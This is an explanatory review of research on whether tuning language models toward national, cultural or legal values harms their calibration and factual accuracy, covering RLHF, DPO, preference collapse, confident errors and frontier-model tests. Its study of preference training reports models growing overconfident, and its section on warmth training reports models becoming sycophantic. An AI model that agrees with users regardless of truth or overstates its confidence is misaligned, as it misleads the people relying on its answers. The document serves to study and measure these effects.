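# Does tuning AI models toward national or cultural values make them less calibrated and less accurate?

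## What value tuning is, and how calibration and factual reliability are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Value tuning is training meant to make a model reflect a chosen set of values, norms or content rules. These may come from a country, a religious or linguistic community, a company or a legislature. Research groups have trained models to answer opinion questions as people in Jordan or South Korea do. AI companies write charters for their assistants, and a Chinese standard covers how models should handle political questions. Some governments back national models, which developers build or adapt for one country or region.

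People also ask value-tuned models factual questions, such as those about drug doses or tax deadlines. Training that changes what a model endorses could also change how often its factual answers are right. It could also affect the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Accuracy and calibration can each get worse without the other doing so.

### From base model to assistant

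Every assistant starts as a base model, which its developers have trained only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how a base model and an assistant differ, using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from that base model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops. Both models name Bush, but they respond differently because of post-training, which is all the training after the base model that shapes how it answers.

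Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect questions paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert calls the reward a proxy at best. This process checks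 whether answers are true only to the extent that the raters did.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but drops the reward model. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, it pushes up the quantity

log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(d)/π₀(d)),

where π is the probability an answer has under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. In words, the chosen answer has to gain ground on the rejected one.

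Developers can also train a model on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts using a list of principles, and later uses the same list to pick the better of two answers. The rewritten drafts serve as SFT examples and the picks serve as preference data. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) lists SFT, RLHF and Constitutional AI as the common ways of shaping a model's character.

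Much of the research on value tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Each adapted weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, B and A together have about 3% as many numbers as W. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter for each of ten cultures and switched on the one needed for each test.

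The choice among these methods affects the values a model ends up with. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the opinions ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained three base models with five sequences of training steps. On questions covered in training, every sequence made the models' answers more one-sided than the training data. This difference was smallest when the last step was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to one prompt. The difference mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

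### Where the values come from

Opinion surveys are the cheapest source of training data. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) turned 50 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion poll, into training examples. One question is whether men make better political leaders than women do. The target answer is "Disagree" in the training set for English-speaking culture and "Strongly agree" in the Arabic set, which averages answers from Jordan and Iraq. Because 50 examples are too few, the team had GPT-4 reword each question while keeping the answer fixed, which at their settings yields 500 more examples per culture. Some rewordings changed the meaning. For example, a question about making one's parents proud became one about bringing "vanity" to them, and the filter for similar meaning failed to remove it.

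A second source is the judgement of local raters. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native Chinese, Arab and Japanese speakers to score answers from nine models on a scale of 1 to 10. One Chinese question was whether it is appropriate to call older people by their first names. An answer explaining that this usually comes across as disrespectful, and that people use titles such as "uncle" or "grandma", scored 9. The best and worst answers to each question form a pair for DPO. *PALMs* (2026) uses preference pairs on a larger scale, tuning one model per country on between 92,348 pairs (France) and 192,696 (India). It first translates all non-English text into English so that differences in language don't affect the comparison between countries.

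With a written charter, the developer states the value and a model applies it. Suppose a charter says that answers should not belittle religious practice, and a user asks whether fasting for a month is stupid. The first draft calls it irrational. Prompted with the principle, the model rewrites the draft to explain why people fast and which medical conditions make it risky. The rewritten version becomes the training example. This rewrite keeps the medical facts, but a clumsier one might omit accurate information about the risks for the sake of respect.

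Legal content rules are the fourth source, and China's are the best known. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names more than 30 risks. Some, such as copyright infringement, are familiar everywhere, while others concern how to answer questions about China's political system and history. A national standard followed in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* describes political censorship as the standard's bottom line. A training example made to satisfy such a rule could pair a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown with a polite refusal. That example directly concerns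 a matter of fact, unlike a survey answer about women in politics.

### Accuracy, calibration and the ways a model shows confidence

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers to distrust.

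The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the number of all answers. Take a model that answers 100 questions with only two levels of confidence.

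| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy in the bin | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 66% | | **0.12** |

Accuracy is 66% and ECE is 0.12. All the error sits in the top bin, where the model is too sure of itself.

ECE has known weaknesses. The result depends on how one draws the bins, and a model can bring it to zero by attaching its overall accuracy, here 66%, to every answer. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, which is the mean squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

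Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The model in the table scores 0.246, and lower is better. Confident errors raise the score more than tentative ones. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, compared with 0.36 for one given with 60% confidence.

Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. Suppose further training lifts the same model to 72 right answers but also makes it 95% confident every time. Accuracy rises by six points, but ECE nearly doubles, to 0.23. The Brier score hardly changes (it goes to about 0.25) because it reflects both properties, and the gain in accuracy offsets most of the loss in calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy rose from 62.8% in the base version to 69.1% in the chat version and ECE rose from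 0.066 to 0.167. A model could also get fewer answers right while its confidence comes to match its accuracy more closely.

Measuring calibration requires a number for the model's confidence, which researchers can get in several ways. With access to the model's internals, they can read the probability it assigns to an answer. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or on a scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use seven steps from "very low" to "very high" and convert them to numbers between 0 and 1. A third way is to infer confidence from the model's behaviour, especially hedging, which means wording such as "probably" or "I am not sure".

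These signals can give very different results. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got an ECE of 0.02 when they asked whether a given answer was right and read off the probability of "true". When they asked the same model to state its confidence as a percentage, ECE was 0.46. Most users see only the text a model writes, not its probabilities. Chat models also express more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer from a user. Readers therefore need to know which signal researchers measured to interpret a claim that a tuning method "preserves calibration".

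Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

### Refusals

A study of value tuning ought to report right, wrong and declined answers separately, because a model that declines a question makes no false statement and might have answered correctly. Suppose value tuning makes the earlier model, which gave 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, decline 20 of the questions, 15 of which it would have got right. It now gives 51 right answers and 29 wrong ones. Its accuracy over all questions drops from 66% to 51%, but its accuracy over the questions it attempts barely changes, at about 64%, and it makes fewer false statements.

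Kalai and colleagues (2025) complain that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense repeat the complaint. On such a benchmark, a lower score could mean that a model has forgotten facts or that it has learned to decline to answer.

Under content rules, refusals may be the intended result. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Chinese national standard requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should decline. In a test on 300 of them, the model must decline at least 95%. A second bank holds at least 500 legitimate questions, and there the model may decline no more than 5%. A model that passes has learned which questions to decline, but refusal rates don't measure whether it could have answered them.

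### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a model scores 80% on a factual test, its developers train it on a country's survey answers, and it then scores 74%. The six-point drop might have come from the way the model was trained rather than from the values in the answers. Training changed the model's weights over several passes through a small set of short answers in one rigid format, which could have lowered the score whatever the answers were.

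A neutral control, a second copy of the starting model fine-tuned on comparable data with the same settings but without the values, helps separate the two. If the control scores 75%, fine-tuning in general accounts for five of the six points lost and the values for one. If the control stays at 80%, the values, or something that came along with them, account for all six. Without a control, researchers can't tell whether the particular values contributed to an alignment tax (a loss of ability from training a model to behave as people want).

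Fine-tuning alone is likely to change a model somewhat. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that applying LoRA leaves a clear signature in a model's internal activity, whatever the data contain. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that training on ordinary instruction data can make a model less accurate on facts it used to get right.

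A control can overturn the obvious interpretation of a result. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on eight datasets, four of political text and four neutral, then gave the models a 62-question test of political leaning. Llama 3 8B's score on social issues shifted significantly after tuning on three of the four political datasets and on all four neutral ones. Without the neutral datasets, the shifts would have looked like an effect of political text. The test itself is part of the problem, because its results also change with the wording of the prompt.

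Comparison with a control can also reveal a loss behind an apparent gain. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a small model on maths solutions that a copy of the same model had written under instructions to favour a particular animal. When the animal was the dragon, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 30.0% to 57.6%. The control, trained on solutions that the copy wrote without that instruction, reached 61.2%, a difference of 3.6 points that a before-and-after comparison would have missed. The difference may well be noise, since the models for two of the six animals scored higher than the control.

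The clearest use of a control so far comes from research on tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, and errors on factual questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. (Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's view whether or not it is right.) They then trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning on those conversations alone can't explain the loss of accuracy. The researchers rightly acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth, and the same doubt applies to any control built by rewriting text.

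Neutral training data is hard to find. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions. Even the balanced answers moved the model to the right. They attribute this to balanced economics still being to the right of GPT-4.1. Their models barely moved on questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, which supports this explanation.

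For survey tuning, a better control may be to tune on the same questions with another country's answers, or with randomly assigned ones, so that only the values change and the format and length stay the same. The ten adapters of Adilazuarda and colleagues happen to come close to this. Comparing one adapter with the untuned model mixes the effects of the values with those of fine-tuning itself, but comparing the adapters with each other removes much of that problem.

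### Questions of fact and questions of value

Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score all require a correct answer to compare with the model's. A benchmark can include a correct answer to "In what year did Brazil become independent?" but not to "Do men make better political leaders than women do?" If a model puts 90% on "disagree" for the second question, there is no record of right and wrong answers to check the 90% against. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that methods for measuring uncertainty on objective tasks don't carry over directly to subjective ones, where much of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

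Calibration is meaningful again if the question is what a population believes. "What share of Jordanians agree that men make better leaders?" is a factual question that a survey can answer. But calibration scores can mislead when researchers treat the majority's answer as the correct one. Suppose a country splits 70 to 30 on each of 100 opinion questions. A model that puts 100% on the majority answer every time gets an accuracy of 100% and an ECE of zero, though it gives no probability to the answer chosen by 30% of the population. A model that puts 70% on the majority answer describes the country exactly but gets an ECE of 0.30. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues against this practice for a similar reason and proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human judgements. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) makes a similar comparison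 and has the model abstain when its confidence is far from the crowd's.

This affects the training data as well as the tests. The examples in *CultureLLM* give one answer per culture. So do the opinion sets of Liu and colleagues, who use majority answers and acknowledge that these lose the disagreement within a group. A model that learns such examples perfectly will give near-certain answers to questions that divide the population. Whether this near-certainty extends to questions of fact has to be tested.

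Whether a question is about facts or values doesn't depend on how sensitive its topic is. The question about first names in *CARE* asks what is customary in China, which an answer can get wrong, even though the question sounds like one about values. How many people died in a massacre is a question of fact, however strongly a government feels about it. Uncertainty in the historical record is a reason for lower confidence, not for treating the answer as an opinion. Territorial disputes are harder because people often ask in one sentence who administers a piece of land, which is a matter of fact, and who ought to, which is not.

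## How preference training makes a model overconfident

Preference training, whether by RLHF or DPO, tends to make a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. Part of this effect comes from the training objective itself and would remain even with careful raters and a perfect reward model. Raters who like confident wording can add to it.

### Why a slight preference can become near-certainty

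RLHF looks for the answer probabilities π that make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point π₀. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this distance, so a smaller β lets the model move further from π₀ to increase its reward.

At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That is only possible if r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer y. Rearranging gives

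π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, credit this solution to the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. For two answers A and B, it is easier to read as odds:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the starting model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%, and raters also prefer A 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 1, training multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 to 1 by 1.5, which gives 2.25 to 1, or 69% for A. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The odds become 86 to 1, so A gets about 99%, even though the starting model and the raters both favoured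 it only 60% of the time.

With β = 1, this calculation matches Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the raters' verdict as new evidence. An answer of 69% would be reasonable if the raters knew something the model didn't. If they rely on the same common knowledge as the text the model learned from, training counts that knowledge twice. With β = 0.1, training counts the raters' verdict ten times.

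Suppose that A is the right answer to 60% of such questions, so the starting model is perfectly calibrated. After training with β = 0.1, the model has lost no facts and still ranks A first, so it is right 60% of the time. But its confidence is now 99%, which raises its ECE from zero to 0.39.

The next table shows the probability of A after training for other values of β and levels of agreement among raters. The starting model assigns A a probability of 60% in every case.

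| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 98.9% |
| 75% | 82% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the model almost never gives the answer that a minority prefers. Without a KL penalty, even a 51 to 49 split among raters makes the optimal model give the majority's answer every time. RLHF reproduces the raters' split exactly only if β = 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does.

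Starting models often strongly favor one answer over another. When the team sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models from Meta, one answer's share of their combined probability was usually close to 0 or 1. The reward model's preferences were much more spread out. The team suspected that this was partly due to length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. A lopsided split between two long answers can therefore reflect their wording as much as any difference in how likely they are to be true.

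The formula describes the end point of training, but real training usually stops earlier. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the bias without removing it, because the target is still biased. So the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

DPO has the same end point if raters judge each pair many times and the data record the split. But preference datasets often contain each pair only once, with one winner, so a pair that 60% of people would order one way looks the same as a pair on which everyone agrees. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training signal then has no natural stopping point. Let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks as Δ grows but never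 reaches zero, so more training always widens the gap.

### From preferred answers to factual questions

The effect on factual questions was known before anyone had explained it. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was clearly better calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training than after.

Much of the preference data consists of open-ended requests, such as asking for advice or a poem, so it isn't obvious why training on it should make a model overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose that preference collapse generalises. In preference collapse, training on a pair of answers pushes the relative probability of the chosen answer above the share of people who would choose it. The model then treats pairs it never saw in training the same way, so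 on a multiple-choice question it puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right.

Researchers tested four open models after RLHF or DPO on a mix of general, medical and science questions and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.142 and 0.201. This shows that such models can be badly calibrated, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers chose these four for their poor calibration. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so they used another group's version. They also inferred that overconfidence spread from one kind of question to another because the models gave too much probability to answer letters, but they did not trace how training on one kind changed the answers to the other.

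### Six models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. A tuned model normally receives a question inside a chat template, which marks the user's words and the assistant's, so a poor result could come from the template instead of the training. To separate the two, the team ran each tuned model both with the template and with the plain prompt they gave the base model. They used the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that option. The ECE results were as follows.

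| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Calibration got worse in all six models, even though accuracy went up. Calibration error rose by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, with 13 points due to the training and just under 3 to the template. In each family, the increase for the larger model was about half that for the smaller one, or less, so the average may not apply to much larger systems. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of preference data from that of supervised fine-tuning.

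The team then presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the models directly how likely it was to be right. The option appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. On average, the tuned models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the assistant's answers than in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. A sycophantic model should have favoured the user's answers instead.

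The researchers call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. Confidence in the four options of one question should total 100%, but it totalled 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message. The bias also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without options. In GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, the difference in confidence was 8 to 22 points.

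The experiment shows that labelling an answer as the model's own changes the confidence the model expresses. It does not show that models overrate their own work, because in the multiple-choice tests the researchers wrote the answers into the assistant's turn, including three wrong options per question that the model might never have picked. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording, since one uses "your answer" and the other "the answer".

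Given this finding, a simple remedy is to paste the model's answer into the user's message when asking for a confidence score. The next table gives average ECE for the three ways of asking.

| Confidence signal | Base | Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

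The trick closes about half the gap to the base models for the first signal and over 80% for the second, and it beats the base models for the third. It needs no retraining and works on models available only through a company's interface. However, an ECE of 0.43 is still very poor. The trick also requires a second query and doesn't change the answer that an ordinary user reads.

### Confident errors and the stages of training

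An average such as expected calibration error (ECE) can hide the most harmful errors. For example, software that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer will miss a wrong answer if the model gives it a probability of 95% or more. Huang and colleagues counted these confident errors in five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer.

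The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which they gave a probability of 95% or more. The tuned models each made between 560 and 2,061. The increase was 10-fold for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 35-fold for Qwen3-8B. Part of the increase occurred because the tuned models gave high probabilities more often, to right answers as well as wrong ones. A fairer measure is the share of confident answers that were wrong, which by the paper's counts rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones. At that level of confidence, no more than about 5% of answers should be wrong, so only the base models were about as reliable as their probabilities implied.

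Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and agreed that 493 were real mistakes, so faulty scoring doesn't explain the result. When the researchers sampled ten new answers with added randomness, the same false name came back in 68% of cases, so asking again and comparing answers would miss most of these errors.

Every version of the paper's counts shows a large rise in confident errors, but the exact multiples are less reliable because the tables are inconsistent. The base version of Mistral-7B makes 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in another, and the tuned version of Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 in one and 924 in another. The tables are also inconsistent about whether accuracy rose or fell.

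The paper's evidence on the chat template is also less clear than it claims. It attributes most of the rise in confident errors to changes in the weights, but removing the template cut these errors from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B. By those figures, the weights alone explain between 15% and 51% of the increase over the base models, far less than the share Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for multiple-choice letters. One possible reason is that a template changes the wording of a written answer much more than it changes a choice among four letters. The prompts are also not quite comparable, because the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models without a template saw none.

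Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 8B through its training, using the copies its makers published after each stage. The model starts from Llama 3.1 8B. Its last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, not a reward model, checks whether an answer is right.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
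| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% |

Every stage of training adds some overconfidence. The model's uncertainty over the first token of its answer also fell at each stage, from roughly that of an even choice among 38 tokens in the base model to that of an even choice among 7 at the end.

SFT raises confidence because it trains the model to put all its probability on the one answer in each example. Confidence also rises in the last stage, even though the reward there depends on being right, because the checker gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model was sure of it or guessed. If one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the first. The formula for RLHF applies to any reward, so a small β sharpens the model's probabilities here just as it does with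 human raters.

In a second series of models, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fall from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rise to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is mostly an artefact of answer length. The SFT model answers in full sentences, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" and "official" pulls the average probability below the 95% threshold for confidence. With a threshold of 80%, the SFT model makes slightly more confident errors than the base model.

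The best evidence that preference training itself causes overconfidence comes from an experiment in which researchers varied only the number of DPO passes, giving Mistral-7B up to ten over the same preference data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, then fell to 2,137 by the tenth, but ECE rose throughout, from 0.28 to 0.41. The tendency in the mathematics does not show up in every model. In Qwen3-8B, DPO did not produce runaway growth in the gap between the top two candidates, which the researchers attribute to the model's high initial uncertainty.

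SFT can also cause much of the narrowing before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from each published stage of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version, which learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO. The "Instruct" version, whose training examples came from more sources, was 38% below the base model after SFT and lost another 23% at DPO. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think version lost 78%. Less varied answers are not the same as overconfident ones, and some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, but the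 result suggests that narrow training data can matter as much as the training method.

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network high confidence forms, using the logit lens, a technique that turns the internal state after each layer into a provisional ranking of possible next tokens. The top two candidates have nearly equal raw scores through the first 26 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. In the last few layers, the gap grows to more than 4, which corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1.

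Confident right answers follow this pattern in both base and tuned models, so the pattern itself does not indicate an error. Post-training changes how many wrong answers also follow it. An appendix reports that the tuned models' rankings are already much more concentrated by layer 16, which seems to conflict with the claim that overconfidence arises only at the end.

Another test suggests that the network keeps information it could use to be better calibrated. The researchers trained a simple classifier on activity in layer 16 to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Given one of each, the classifier ranked the right answer higher 75% of the time in the base model and 77% of the time after ten passes of DPO.

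### Does this hold for frontier models?

Apart from the GPT-4 chart and the check on GPT-5.2, all this evidence comes from open models, most of them small, and nobody had tuned any of them to a national set of values. The leading companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the before-and-after comparison with those companies' models. Outsiders can measure how well the finished models state their confidence, and the results from 2026 are mixed.

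*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 under a preregistered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

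One of their tests asks the model to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, and to state the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. Reasoning models typically go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so heavy post-training doesn't necessarily lead to overconfident statements.

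*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar results for the best models. It gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been at a particular place on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest Brier scores, 0.103 each, about the same as the one human volunteer who took the test (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

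A model that is well calibrated on one test can be overconfident on another. Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz on reading charts in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% confidence on average but was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy. The quiz has only 34 underlying questions, and most of the models got nearly everything right, so they had little room to be overconfident.

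The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62% over 87 conjectures, but it settled nine, or 10%. Stating 50% every time would have earned a better Brier score. The ranking was still useful, since in about 71% of pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the model had given the settled one the higher chance. But because the model chose the list by its own estimates, the list favours problems it had overrated. Predicting success on a research problem is also a different task from judging whether a recalled fact is right.

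None of these studies can isolate the effect of preference training, because none compares a model with its base version. They also measure the confidence a model states in its text, while the mathematics above concerns its token probabilities. Developers can train a model to state sensible percentages even if those probabilities remain too sharp. The frontier results therefore don't refute the mechanism, but they show that the finished product need not be overconfident.

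### What the mechanism predicts for value tuning

The RLHF formula depends only on the starting probabilities, the reward gap and β, not on the answers' content. If Jordanian raters prefer one answer by 75 to 25 and American raters prefer the opposite answer by the same margin, the reward gap has the same size but the opposite sign. With a small β, training on either group's preferences produces a near-certain model. The mechanism should therefore produce overconfidence whichever country's values the developers choose.

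The starting point matters more when β is large. If the model again starts by giving answer A 60%, but 60% of raters now prefer B, then with β = 1 the raters' preference offsets the model's and it ends at 50–50, less certain than before. With β = 0.1 it ends at 97.5% for B. Gentle tuning toward values that the starting model doesn't share could therefore make it less confident at first, and stronger tuning could then make it confident in the other direction.

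The model becomes much more confident when raters agree more. In the earlier table, at β = 0.5, raising agreement from 60% to 90% increases the model's confidence from 77% to 99%. Value tuning often raises agreement on purpose. Detailed guidelines tell raters which answer to prefer. A single model may judge answers against a written charter, and it will probably make the same choice most times it sees the same pair. A content rule may allow only one response. In each case, the training data show more agreement than the population has, so the model should become more certain than if raters were free to disagree.

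Unlike preference training, supervised fine-tuning on survey answers trains a model to match the proportions in its examples. If 60% of the examples for a question have the answer "agree" and 40% have "disagree", the model that best fits them answers "agree" 60% of the time. Fine-tuning makes answers more one-sided mainly when the examples leave out the minority answer, as they do in *CultureLLM*. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of the theory, and it supports the theory only partly. Their models became more one-sided than the data, but least so when reinforcement learning came last, so the simple formula doesn't predict which methods have the largest effect.

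These findings concern the questions that the raters judged. Value tuning may also make a model overconfident about facts such as drug doses or tax deadlines if, as Xiao and colleagues proposed, overconfidence spreads from preferences to facts. None of these experiments tested that with value data. The added harm might be small because developers often start from an assistant that has already been through post-training, which may have caused much of the loss of calibration. The Mistral-7B experiment shows that further preference training can worsen calibration, but the Qwen3-8B experiment shows that it doesn't always.

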